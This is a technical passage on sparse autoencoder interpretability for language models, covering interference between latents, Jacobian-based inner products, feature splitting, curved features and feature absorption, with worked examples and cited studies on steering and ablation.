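This bias cancels the average interference that latent i receives when it fires. It cannot cancel the interference on each input, because it is a single number. The biases in the trained autoencoders came close to this formula, especially in TopK models. Such a bias reflects the training inputs, so it does not correct for the extra interference from an edit.

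### Readouts can differ from decoder directions

As in the construction by Garg and colleagues, two overlapping latents do not have to interfere if the readouts compensate. Take unit vectors d_1 and d_2 with an overlap of 0.5. The readouts

v_1 = (d_1 − 0.5 d_2)/0.75 and v_2 = (d_2 − 0.5 d_1)/0.75

satisfy v_1·d_1 = v_2·d_2 = 1 and v_1·d_2 = v_2·d_1 = 0. Steering along d_1 then leaves the readout of latent 2 unchanged, although the overlap predicts a change of half the steering strength. Each readout is 30 degrees away from its latent's decoder direction and about 15% longer.

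The same method works for any set of linearly independent directions, but not for a whole dictionary with more latents than dimensions. In that case, no set of n-dimensional readouts can each return exactly 1 for their own latent and exactly 0 for all the others. The readouts can cancel interference only among selected latents, and the best readouts depend on which latents are active.

Costa and Tolooshams found evidence that training selects in this way. They trained autoencoders with 16,384 latents, 40 active at a time, on the residual stream of the small language model Pythia-160M. When they let the encoder directions differ from the decoder directions, latents that often fired strongly together tended to have positively overlapping decoder directions, but the inner product of one latent's encoder row with the other's decoder direction was close to zero. Decoder overlap therefore overstated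 the interference between these latents.

The inner product of encoder row i with d_j also need not equal that of row j with d_i, so there is no reason to expect symmetry. An autoencoder's encoder is not part of the language model, and the experiment does not show how later layers read the residual stream. But those layers have their own weights, so they can also read a feature along a different direction from the one used to write it.

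*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives a more general reason to distinguish readouts from edit directions. Suppose an invertible matrix A changes the coordinates of the activation space, and later layers change to compensate. Each edit direction d becomes Ad, and each readout v becomes A^{−T}v, where A^{−T} is the inverse transpose of A. The product v·d stays the same, so edits have the same effects. But the dot product of two edit directions, d_i·d_j, generally changes unless A only rotates or reflects the space. Yao and colleagues prove that no general rule can turn readouts into edit directions consistently under all such changes. A rule needs an inner product, which defines which directions are orthogonal.

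A sparse autoencoder's inner product comes from its training loss. Yao and colleagues point out that an affine change of coordinates, with matching changes to the encoder and decoder, can leave every latent's activation the same but generally changes the squared reconstruction error. That error weighs mistakes of the same length equally in every direction, even if later layers respond strongly to one direction and hardly at all to another. The angles in the dictionary therefore need not match the angles that matter for the model's computation.

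Interference also depends on how often two latents fire together. Costa and Tolooshams define the effective interference between latents i and j as (d_i·d_j)E[z_i z_j], averaged over inputs. It is zero if the two never fire together, however large their overlap. Training then does little to separate their directions, because the overlap causes no error on ordinary inputs. Steering can expose the overlap by adding d_j in a context where latent i is active and latent j would have been inactive. Ablating latent j cannot do this at the same token position, because it changes nothing where latent j is inactive.

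### The Jacobian sets the relevant angles

Let F be the function that the rest of the network applies to h. Its outputs could be, for example, the logits, which are the scores the network converts into next-token probabilities. The Jacobian J of F is the matrix of its partial derivatives, with one column for each dimension of h and one row for each output, which is the readout for that output. A small steering edit changes the outputs by approximately αJd_j.

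Two latents have similar downstream effects if Jd_i and Jd_j point in similar directions. The inner product that measures this is

(Jd_i)·(Jd_j) = d_iᵀ(JᵀJ)d_j

It gives the same angles as the ordinary inner product only if JᵀJ is a multiple of the identity matrix, meaning the later layers are equally sensitive to every direction.

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, combine these angles with the latents' firing patterns. They define the causal similarity of two latents by comparing the output changes from ablating each one. For every input they take the inner product of the two changes, then average over inputs and divide by the root-mean-square sizes of the changes. To first order, ablating latent j changes the outputs by −z_jJd_j. If J is the same on every input, the average separates into a part for the activations and a part for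 the directions:

causal similarity = (E[z_i z_j] / √(E[z_i²]E[z_j²])) × cos(Jd_i, Jd_j)

The first factor is co-activation, which is 0 if the latents never fire together and 1 if their strengths are always proportional. The absolute value of the causal similarity can't exceed the co-activation, because a cosine is always between -1 and 1.

Decoder overlap appears nowhere in the formula. Suvorikova and colleagues also prove that it places no constraint on co-activation, nor co-activation on it, even when the autoencoder reconstructs every activation perfectly. The proof uses two simple cases:

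- All activations lie along one unit vector g, so h = zg with z ≥ 0. Both latents have the direction g, but one fires when z is at most 2 and the other when z is larger. Their overlap is 1 and their co-activation is 0.
- Activations have the form h = z(g_1 + g_2), where g_1 and g_2 are orthogonal unit vectors. One latent has the direction g_1, the other has g_2, and both always fire at strength z. Their overlap is 0 and their co-activation is 1.

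The later layers can also change the angles between directions. Suppose an activation space has two dimensions, and two latents have orthogonal directions d_1 = (1, 1)/√2 and d_2 = (1, −1)/√2. If the later layers leave the first coordinate unchanged and multiply the second by s, then Jd_1 = (1, s)/√2 and Jd_2 = (1, −s)/√2, and the cosine between them is (1 − s²)/(1 + s²).

| Sensitivity to the second coordinate, s | Overlap of d_1 and d_2 | Cosine of their effects |
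|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

When s is 0, steering by α along either direction changes the output by (0.71α, 0). The two edits are identical from then on, so editing latent 1 also changes everything that latent 2 controls. Orthogonality in the dictionary does not prevent this, and side effects can be large even when s is only moderately small. If the two latents always fire together with equal strength, ablating either also has the same effect, and their causal similarity is 1. If they never fire together, their causal similarity is 0, even though steering along them still has identical effects. The cosine alone is therefore a better predictor of steering effects than causal similarity.

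Large overlaps can mislead in the opposite way. Suvorikova and colleagues construct two latents that point in nearly the same direction but have opposite effects. For example, the directions (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), scaled to unit length, have an overlap of 0.98. If only the second coordinate affects the later layers, the two directions have exactly opposite effects. Each effect is about a tenth as large as that of an equally strong edit along the second coordinate.

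The Jacobian mainly determines which latents share effects, and it cannot remove the overlap that comes from having more latents than dimensions. The vectors Jd_1 to Jd_m span at most n dimensions, so after scaling to unit length they have the same lower limit on total squared overlap as the decoder directions. If half the dimensions don't affect later layers, the limit is higher, so the Welch bound in the example rises from 0.019 to 0.028.

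It also explains how latents can act independently without being selective. When J is constant, the effect of two edits together is the sum of their separate effects, so they never interact. But the effect of a single edit, given by Jd_j, can still change many outputs. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) steered latents for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. The edits hardly interacted, but steering a latent chosen for one concept often affected the others.

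### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, made much the same argument earlier for the last step of a language model, where the Jacobian is constant. In that step, the logit for each word y is the inner product of the final context vector λ and a learned vector γ(y). For any invertible matrix A, replacing every γ(y) with Aγ(y) and every λ with A^{−T}λ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The training objective depends only on these probabilities, so it gives no reason for ordinary angles between word vectors to have meaning.

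Park and colleagues therefore give each concept two vectors, a readout γ̄ and a steering vector λ̄. For the concept of male versus female, they estimate the readout by averaging differences such as γ("queen") − γ("king"). Its inner product with λ indicates how strongly the model favors "queen" over "king". The steering vector raises that preference without changing any concept that can vary independently, such as whether the text is in English or French. To do this, it must have a positive inner product with its own concept's readout and zero inner product with the readouts of all independent concepts.

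Their causal inner product is one under which the readouts of independent concepts are orthogonal. To estimate it, they assume that such concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn at random from the vocabulary. Knowing that a random word is French, for instance, says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The assumption does not determine a unique inner product, and they choose the simplest option:

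⟨γ̄_1, γ̄_2⟩ = γ̄_1ᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ̄_2

The steering vector for a concept is Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄, where γ̄ is the concept's readout vector and Cov(γ) is the covariance of the word vectors across the vocabulary. The steering and readout vectors usually point in different directions.

The causal inner product is the Jacobian's inner product for the last step, from λ to the logits. The logits are linear in λ, and adding the same number to every logit does not change the probabilities, so only their differences from the average matter. For these centered logits, JᵀJ is Cov(γ) times the vocabulary size. The inner product of two steering vectors under Cov(γ) equals the causal inner product of their readouts. If it is zero, the two edits' changes to the logits are uncorrelated across the vocabulary.

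Park and colleagues tested the idea on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta. Under their inner product, most pairs among 27 concepts were nearly orthogonal, while related concepts, such as different verb forms, overlapped more. They then added the steering vector for male versus female in contexts such as "Long live the". This made "queen" more likely relative to "king" but hardly changed the likelihood of "King" relative to "king". In their printed example, a strong enough edit made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five.

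The steering results support the method better than the near-orthogonality does. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a reply, reports the same orthogonality almost everywhere, including where it should not occur. One possible explanation is that LLaMA-2's vectors have 4,096 entries, and random directions in that many dimensions have a typical overlap of only 1/64. Near-orthogonality between two concepts is therefore weak evidence that an inner product has captured their independence.

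Some evidence suggests that the choice of inner product affects what autoencoders learn. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) describes autoencoders trained on word vectors with and without a change of coordinates that makes the causal inner product the ordinary one. Without the change, the latents had no coherent meaning.

Changing the inner product also cannot make more concepts mutually orthogonal than the space has dimensions. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the example of three independent concepts in two dimensions, where editing one inevitably affects others. The causal inner product can therefore guarantee isolated edits for at most n concepts in an n-dimensional space.

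### When the Jacobian depends on the context

Park and colleagues leave intermediate layers to future work, although most edits to sparse autoencoder latents take place there. The attention heads, MLP blocks and normalization steps between such a layer and the output are all nonlinear, so J depends on h and may not be constant.

Duan measures this with a stability score. For each context, the change in the logits is approximately αJ(h)d_j, and the score is the average cosine between these changes and their mean. If J were constant, small edits would change the logits in the same direction in every context, and the score would be 1. A low score would mean that J is not constant, but we could not tell from it whether the decoder overlaps were large or small.

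The factorization by Suvorikova and colleagues also holds only when J is constant. When J varies, they can still bound causal similarity by co-activation if they weight each input by how strongly the latents affect the output there. Two latents that often fire together may have little causal similarity if one affects the output only on inputs where the other does not.

An experimenter can compute J before making any edit, by running the model on a context and differentiating. This takes more computation than comparing dictionary directions, and the result describes only small changes around that context. For larger ablations, Suvorikova and colleagues show that the first-order estimate is off by at most ½Hz_j² if the second derivative of F never exceeds H in size along the path of the edit. The same argument gives a bound of ½Hα² for steering. The predicted effect grows in proportion to α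 but the error bound grows with α², so a tenfold increase in strength can make the relative error ten times as large.

The bound has to hold along the whole path, because a function can look perfectly linear at the starting point. For example, F(x) = x + Kx³ has slope 1 and second derivative zero at x = 0, so the first-order estimate for a step of −1 is a change of −1. The actual change is −1 − K, which can be arbitrarily far from the estimate.

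## Feature splitting, where one concept is spread over several latents

Trained dictionaries contain groups of latents that overlap far more than the limited number of dimensions requires. Some of these groups come from feature splitting, in which several narrower latents replace one broad latent. Editing one of the narrow latents may miss most of the concept or unintentionally change other parts of it.

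*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) first reported feature splitting. Its dictionaries, trained on a one-layer language model with 512 MLP neurons, ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents. In one example, recounted in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025), a small dictionary had a single latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A larger dictionary had three latents in its place: one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 text that encodes ordinary characters.

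### Detecting a split

Chanin and colleagues look for splits within a single dictionary. They pick a property, such as whether a word starts with L, and train a probe on all the latents with a penalty that pushes most of its weights toward zero. They keep the k latents with the largest weights and train a second probe on those alone. They measure this probe's F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of its detections that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases it detects). If F1 rises by more than 0.03 when the probe uses k + 1 latents instead of k, they count the extra latent as part of a split.

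One Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B has 16,384 latents, of which about 105 are active per token. Latent 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l", and latent 7657 fires on tokens that start with a capital "L". When a first-letter probe can use two latents instead of one, its F1 score rises sharply for L but hardly changes for N.

The jumps that Chanin and colleagues took as signs of splitting were small, typically between 0.05 and 0.1. If the first latent makes no false detections and the second finds every case that the first misses, a rise from 0.9 to 1 means the second latent covers only 18% of the cases. Under the same assumptions, the cutoff of 0.03 misses any split in which the second latent covers less than about 6%.

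The test also requires labeled examples, so it finds splits only in concepts that a researcher has thought to look for. It depends on when latents fire, not on their decoder directions, so two latents can complement each other as classifiers regardless of how much those directions overlap.

Chanin and colleagues found more splitting in dictionaries with fewer active latents per token. They do not consider splitting necessarily harmful, because both L latents are easy to identify and some users may want to treat them separately. They worry more about absorption, which leaves arbitrary-looking gaps in a general latent.

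### Finer structure or a product of training

One explanation for feature splitting is that the model itself distinguishes the narrower concepts, but a small dictionary has too few latents to represent them separately. Another is that the training objective rewards narrow latents whether or not the model makes these distinctions. Leask and colleagues found evidence for both.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" transplanted latents between dictionaries of different sizes, including eight for GPT-2 small with 768 to 98,304 latents. If adding a latent to a smaller dictionary reduces the reconstruction error, the smaller dictionary lacked that information. If the error rises, the latent duplicates information the dictionary already had. The latent's highest cosine similarity to any latent in the smaller dictionary was a good predictor of the effect. In GPT-2 small,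 latents below 0.7 tended to reduce the error and the others tended to increase it. For two Gemma Scope dictionaries, the threshold was about 0.4.

A GPT-2 dictionary with 1,536 latents had 657 with no close match in the dictionary half its size. One of them fired on "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had overlaps of only about 0.3. Adding these 657 latents to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%, so widening a dictionary does add information. But many of the remaining latents were finer versions of existing ones. Replacing the existing latents with these finer versions almost always reduced the number of latents active per input, which the sparsity penalty encourages.

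Some of the finer latents resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary at once, which simple splitting does not explain. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with colored shapes. A dictionary can describe three colors and three shapes with six latents, two of which fire on each input. Only one has to fire per input if the dictionary has nine latents, one for each combination. The larger dictionary is sparser, although it contains no new information.

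Latents in this example overlap when they share a color or a shape. If the directions for the colors and shapes are all orthogonal, the unit-length direction for "blue square" is (blue + square)/√2. Its overlap is 0.5 with "blue circle" and 0 with "red circle". Steering toward "blue square" at strength 1 raises the readouts of "blue" and "square" by 0.71 each. The dictionary also has no latent for blue alone. Ablating all three blue latents removes blue everywhere, but also removes the shapes of the blue objects.

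To see how common such combinations are, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents. This meta-dictionary had 2,304 directions and used about four of them to describe each original latent. A latent for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into directions for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's components, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the meta-dictionary explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so a large part of each latent was not a combination of these shared components.

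Dictionaries trained in the same way can learn different latents, which suggests that splits don't simply reveal the model's own features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared dictionaries that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if both its encoder and decoder directions had an overlap of at least 0.7 with those of its counterpart. Two dictionaries for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents, and two larger ones for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Wider dictionaries agreed less. Autoencoders that penalize the sum of the activations agreed more, which may explain why Leask and colleagues found close matches for 94% of latents between GPT-2 dictionaries of equal size.

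### One binary attribute, many latents

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that the objective can produce splits. The paper examines how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The correct answer is the name that appears only once, and one thing the model represents is whether this name came first or second.

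This attribute has only two values, but in one attention head, autoencoders trained on such sentences consistently split it into ten or more latents. Each latent fired on a small subset of the sentences with the same name order. These subsets hardly overlapped and had no clear meaning. Autoencoders with different random starts or different training sentences found latents that were more similar than expected by chance, so overfitting to one sample cannot fully explain the split.

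Makelov and colleagues then reproduced the effect in data with only two categories. Each point is either μ or −μ, plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 1 in each of its 100 coordinates. Since μ has length 2, more than 95% of points are on the correct side of the boundary between the categories. A person would choose a solution with two latents, one along μ and one along −μ.

They compared this solution with an untrained dictionary of 1,000 latents. They drew the latents' directions at random from a scaled copy of the same data distribution, adjusting only the scale and using one fixed bias. The random dictionary had a lower total loss than the best two-latent dictionary at every sparsity penalty they examined, up to the point where the two latents almost never fired. They estimated both losses for unlimited data, so more training examples would not change the result. Autoencoders they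 trained on this data with many latents available also learned solutions with many latents.

This happens because most of the variation in the data has nothing to do with the two categories. The average squared length of a point is 104, and noise contributes 100 of that. The line through μ and −μ accounts for 5, so two latents on that line leave at least 95% of the total unexplained. A thousand random directions can reconstruct some of the noise. Whether language models behave like this depends on how much variation surrounds their concepts and whether that variation is noise or information that the model uses.

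In this dictionary, latents that divide up one concept hardly overlap. Two random directions from the same category have an expected overlap of about 4/104, or 0.04, with a typical deviation of 0.1, so a search for large overlaps would not reveal that they belong to the same category.

### Curved features

Some concepts vary continuously, so a dictionary has no natural place to divide them. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues studied colors, temperatures, years and days of the week in Llama 3.1 8B (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, 2026). The activations for each concept lay along a curve or surface, with similar values close together.

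A dictionary can represent such a curve in several ways. In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the whole curve and varies in strength along it. In shattering, each latent fires on its own stretch. In dilution, many latents with overlapping ranges fire together. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 and found mostly dilution, since reconstructing a curve took far more latents than the curve has dimensions. When the curve represented calendar years, some latents fired on years ending in a particular digit, while others carried information about the decade.

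Bhalla and colleagues prove a guarantee that a dictionary captures a curve, which requires the same coherence condition as sparse recovery, with k now the number of latents that span the curve. For a circle in a plane, the coherence must be below 1/3, so the guarantee does not apply if any two sibling latents in the dictionary have an overlap of 0.8.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, show why training may assign many latents to a single curved feature. When they trained autoencoders on points on a circle, each extra latent let the others cover shorter arcs, and the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens. In a simulation with one curved feature and many ordinary ones, nearly all of a dictionary's 100 million latents went to the curved feature, and the dictionary learned only 3 million features.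 But when the points also varied in distance from the center, the loss soon leveled off and the autoencoders did not divide the circle so finely. Michaud and colleagues leave open which case is closer to real language models.

They expect overlaps close to 1 when many latents cover a simple curve. This makes sense for neighboring latents, but latents farther apart can point in very different directions. Suppose seven latents, one for each day of the week, are evenly spaced around a circle. Adjacent days overlap by 0.62, days two apart by −0.22 and days three apart by −0.90. Bhalla and colleagues found that decoder overlap failed to group by concept nine latents for colors, days and temperatures. Statistics on which latents tend to fire together or separately did much better.

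The circle also shows why steering one latent can go wrong. If Wednesday's activation has length 1, adding Thursday's direction at strength 1 gives a vector that points halfway between the two days and has length 1.8. The same edit applied to Sunday leaves a vector of length 0.45, because the two directions mostly cancel. Moving from Wednesday to Thursday requires subtracting Wednesday's direction as well as adding Thursday's.

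Bhalla and colleagues suggest that single-latent steering is often unreliable because it pushes activations off the curve in this way. When they steered between the average activations for two values, such as Wednesday and Thursday, the model's predictions changed smoothly. This shows that the curve affects behavior, but the experiment did not test single-latent steering.

Curved features also weaken the argument from disagreement between dictionaries, because two autoencoders can divide the same curve at different points. The boundary may be arbitrary even if the variation is real. The important question for edits is whether later layers respond differently to the narrower concepts, which comparing dictionaries cannot answer.

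### Ablating and steering siblings

Suvorikova and colleagues describe an idealized split of a broad latent with strength z and direction d. The split dictionary divides the inputs into separate sets A_1, A_2 and so on, and gives each set its own latent. These sibling latents all have direction d, and sibling i has strength z on inputs in A_i and zero elsewhere. Exactly one sibling is active wherever the broad latent would be, so the reconstruction is the same.

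The siblings have an overlap of 1 but a co-activation of 0. The co-activation of sibling i with the broad latent is

√(m_i/m)

where m_i is the average of z² over all inputs, counting only those in A_i, and m is the sum of all the m_i. For three equal siblings, this is 0.58. Its square, m_i/m, is the share of the broad latent's squared activation that the sibling carries. If the Jacobian is constant, ablating the sibling has the same share of the mean squared effect of ablating the broad latent. Firing statistics can therefore show in advance how much of a concept an ablation will miss, which decoder overlap cannot.

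Because the latents that share the concept all have the same direction, steering along any of them is the same edit. In any given context, the effect is therefore the same whichever latent is chosen, however nonlinear the later layers are.

Real siblings rarely have identical directions. Suppose a latent for mathematics splits into latents for algebra, geometry and statistics, and each pair has an overlap of 0.8. We can write their directions as

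d_i = √0.8 c + √0.2 e_i

where c is a direction for mathematics in general, e_i is specific to one subject, and all four of these unit vectors are orthogonal. Suppose also that each subject activates only its own latent, at strength 1, and that later layers detect mathematics by the readout c·h.

| Text | Readout of mathematics before the edit | After ablating the algebra latent | After steering by −1 along its direction |
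|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 0.89 | 0 | 0 |
| Geometry | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Statistics | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Unrelated | 0 | 0 | −0.89 |

Ablating only the algebra latent removes mathematics from algebra texts but not from the other two kinds of mathematical text. Steering removes it from all three kinds, but also pushes unrelated text away from mathematics. Ablating all three latents would remove mathematics wherever it occurs without affecting unrelated text.

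Steering in the positive direction along one latent's direction also raises the readouts of its siblings. On unrelated text, steering toward algebra at strength 1 raises the algebra readout to 1 and the other two to 0.8. If each latent fires above 0.9, only the algebra latent fires. At strength 1.2, the other two readouts reach 0.96 and all three latents fire. Steering along all three directions at strength 1 raises every readout by 2.6, so an experimenter who finds the whole family and steers along each direction at the usual strength will overshoot.

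These figures assume that later layers read each subject along its decoder direction. If their readouts compensate for the overlap, steering toward algebra leaves the readouts for geometry and statistics unchanged but still raises the readout for mathematics by 0.89. Two edits of strength 1 whose directions overlap by 0.8 also differ by a vector of length 0.63, and later layers may be very sensitive to that difference.

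### When overlap is the intended effect

Whether changes in the sibling latents count as a side effect depends on the purpose of the edit. They are intended if the goal is to make the model talk more about mathematics, but a side effect if someone wants algebra without geometry.

Removing the overlap can therefore remove most of an edit's intended effect. If we subtract from the algebra direction its overlap with its two siblings, steering along what remains changes the readout of mathematics by only 0.10 instead of 0.89. The edit is more selective because it has lost most of the concept that the siblings share.

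Feature splitting complicates the crowding prediction that latents with close neighbors cause more side effects. A latent with several siblings is crowded, and steering it may change all of them, so an experimenter who counts changed latents will record several side effects. In a narrower dictionary, the same change might appear as the intended change to a single broad latent. Changes to siblings should count as separate side effects only if the difference between the siblings matters for the edit.

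Splitting does not always cause crowding either. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) found distinct latents with nearly identical decoder directions, especially among the latents that contribute most to the total activation. But the siblings in the Gaussian example are almost orthogonal, and distant points on a curve can have negative overlaps. Even two latents that each overlap with the same broad latent by 0.7 can overlap with each other by anything from −0.02 to 1.

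### Evidence from interventions

Ablating a latent changes nothing at positions where it does not fire, so part of the prediction about ablation is true by definition. Experiments still need to test whether the sibling latents represent the same concept at those positions, and whether the model uses it.

Makelov and colleagues measured how many latents they had to change to alter one attribute of a sentence. As a benchmark, they built a dictionary from average activations, with one direction for each attribute value. Swapping one direction for another usually gave the same prediction as replacing the whole activation with one from a sentence that had the desired value. With autoencoders trained on the task, changing two to six latents could alter the name order but had only a small effect on the name the model should output. With autoencoders trained on general web text, a noticeable effect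 often required changing 32 or more latents.

These results show that one latent is often not enough, but a clean split, where only one sibling fires on each sentence, cannot explain them. The method chose latents separately for each sentence, so removing the active sibling and adding its counterpart would have been enough. The need for 32 latents suggests that many carried the attribute at once, as in dilution, or that the dictionary represented it badly. A poor dictionary is plausible because task-trained autoencoders with fixed random decoder directions performed about as well as the ones trained on web text.

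Leask and colleagues report a test that also measures effects on other concepts. They train a probe for each of several classes, ablate up to 50 latents chosen for one class, and compare the damage to that class's probe with the damage to the others. The difference tended to shrink as the GPT-2 dictionaries grew, though not at every step. Splitting would produce this pattern if the chosen latents cover less of the concept in a wider dictionary. But greater damage to the other probes would also shrink the difference, so the difference alone cannot show whether the ablation missed more of the concept's latents or did more damage to other concepts.

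The prediction that steering one sibling latent moves the others rests mainly on the overlap between their directions. An experimenter could test it by steering along the algebra direction in geometry texts and comparing the result with steering along the geometry direction at the same strength. If the two edits have the same effect on the model's output, the split makes no difference to steering in those texts. If the effects differ, later layers respond differently to the two directions despite their overlap.

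## Feature absorption, where a specific latent takes over a general one

In feature absorption, unlike in a clean split, the broad latent survives, but more specific latents take over its direction on some inputs. An edit to the general latent therefore misses some cases its label covers, and an edit to a specific latent removes more than its label suggests. Absorption occurs even when the model's features are orthogonal, so a shortage of dimensions does not cause it.

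### Why training favors absorption

Chanin and colleagues explain absorption with two features that form a hierarchy. The parent, such as "starts with S", can occur without the child, but the child, such as "is the word *short*", occurs only with the parent. Their directions w_1 and w_2 are orthogonal and have unit length, and each feature has strength 1 when present. The autoencoder has one latent for each feature, and a number δ from 0 to 1 sets the degree of absorption.

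| | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| General latent | w_1 − δw_2 | w_1 |
| Specific latent | w_2 | w_2 + δw_1 |

When only the parent is present, h = w_1. The general latent fires at 1, the specific latent stays silent, and the reconstruction is exact. When both features are present, h = w_1 + w_2. The general latent then fires at 1 − δ and the specific latent at 1, which gives

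(1 − δ)w_1 + (w_2 + δw_1) = w_1 + w_2

The reconstruction is exact for every δ, but the two activations add up to 2 − δ. If p_both is the probability that both features are present and p_parent the probability that the parent is present alone, the average sum of the activations is

p_both(2 − δ) + p_parent

An autoencoder that penalizes this sum can lower its loss by raising δ, without losing accuracy. The loss is lowest at δ = 1, where the general latent does not activate when the child feature is present.

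In this proof, the specific latent's decoder direction has length √(1 + δ²). Scaling it to unit length increases the latent's activation by the same factor, but when both features are present, the sum of the activations still falls from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.41 at δ = 1. A penalty on the number of active latents does not fall with partial absorption, because both latents fire until δ reaches 1, when only one does.

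Chanin and colleagues then trained an autoencoder with four latents on four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions. One feature was present on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. Next, the experimenters let one of the rarer features occur only with the common one, still on 5% of inputs. The latent for the common feature now fell silent whenever the rarer one was present, and the rarer feature's latent acquired a decoder direction that combined both. The other two latents did not change. The general latent therefore missed 20% of the cases it should have detected, although the dictionary had a latent for every feature. (In a related problem called hedging, correlated features distort dictionaries that have too few latents.)

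Absorption can also be partial. In another run, where the parent's strength varied, the general latent fired at 0.22 when both features had strength 1. It fired at 0.12 when the parent's strength was 0.9 and not at all when it was 0.75. These numbers fit a specific latent that always adds 0.78 of the parent's direction, while the general latent supplies the remainder. At 0.75 the remainder is negative, and a latent cannot have a negative activation. Partial absorption also appeared when the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, with the general latent firing at 0.67 when both were present.

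Absorption also appeared without a penalty on activations, in a BatchTopK autoencoder, which instead fixes the average number of active latents per input. In that autoencoder, representing two features with one latent leaves room for another latent to fire, which improves the reconstruction.

Which latent wins depends on how many children are present at once. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider a family of concepts such as fruit, whose children include apple, banana and pear. Each child's direction is v + αr_i, where v is the direction of the family and the r_i are orthogonal to v and to one another. If k children are present, giving each its own latent costs λk in sparsity penalty and leaves no error. A single latent for the family costs only λ but leaves a squared error of α²k. The family latent is cheaper when

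λ > α²k/(k − 1)

With only one child present, the family latent is never cheaper, because it has the same penalty and a larger error. Spelling is such a case. A token is only one word at a time, so a latent for the word costs less than a latent for its first letter, provided the dictionary has room for it. (Zhang and colleagues use "absorption" for the opposite outcome, in which the family latent replaces its children.)

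### The word "short"

The best-documented case comes from a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. The dictionary has 16,384 latents and an L0 of 59, matching the example in the earlier calculations. Chanin and colleagues prompted the model with lines such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and trained a probe for each letter on the residual stream at the word's token. Latent 6510 detects words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. In one prompt, it fired on every S-word except "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word such as "short" and "SHORT", fired instead.

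To find out which latents the model relied on to spell "short", the researchers ablated them one at a time and measured the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other 25. Ablating latent 1085 lowered this score by more than 6, while ablating any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. When they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 and ablated what was left, the effect on spelling disappeared.

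The part they removed accounts for only 1.4% of the squared length of latent 1085's decoder direction, since its overlap with the probe is 0.12. Latent 6510 has about five times as much overlap, or roughly 0.60. Judging by overlap alone, latent 1085 should matter only a fifth as much for the first letter. But on "short" it fires about five times as strongly as latent 6510 does on the words it detects. In units of latent 6510's usual activation, the contributions along the probe's direction are

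- latent 6510 on a typical S-word: 1 × 0.60 = 0.60
- latent 1085 on "short": 5 × 0.12 = 0.60

Absorption should produce this match. If the child feature is s times as strong as the parent, then h = w_1 + s w_2. A single latent that represents both has the unit-length direction (w_1 + s w_2)/√(1 + s²) and must fire at √(1 + s²).

| Strength of the child, s | Overlap of the specific latent with w_1 | Activation | Overlap × activation |
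|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 3.2 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 8.1 | 1 |

As the child feature gets stronger, the specific latent overlaps less with the parent feature, but its activation grows by the same factor, so it still adds the parent at full strength in every row. A small overlap is therefore not evidence that absorption is weak.

An overlap of 0.12 is nearly six times the typical overlap between random directions in this space. If all 16,384 latents had random directions, the chance that any of them would overlap this much with the probe would be about 1 in 7,000, so the match is unlikely to be an accident. This argument works only for comparisons with the probe, because a random dictionary of this shape would contain about one pair of latents with an overlap of 0.12 or more. It also doesn't cover every case. Chanin and colleagues report that absorbing latents usually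 have an overlap of 0.05 to 0.15 with the probe, and about 130 of the 16,384 latents would reach 0.05 by chance if their directions were random.

### Counting absorbed words

To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues first find the main latents for each letter, using the same sparse probes they use to detect splitting. They then look for words that the full probe classifies correctly even though none of the main latents activate. For each of these words, they estimate how ablating each latent changes the spelling score. A word counts as absorbed if the latent whose ablation lowers the score most has an overlap of at least 0.025 with the probe, and ablating it lowers the score by at least 1.0 more than ablating the next latent. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe classifies correctly.

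The researchers chose these cutoffs by inspecting examples, and they argue that any lead between 0.5 and 3.0 would work about as well. Passing the overlap cutoff is weak evidence of absorption, since about 11% of random directions would pass it. The evidence comes mainly from the ablations.

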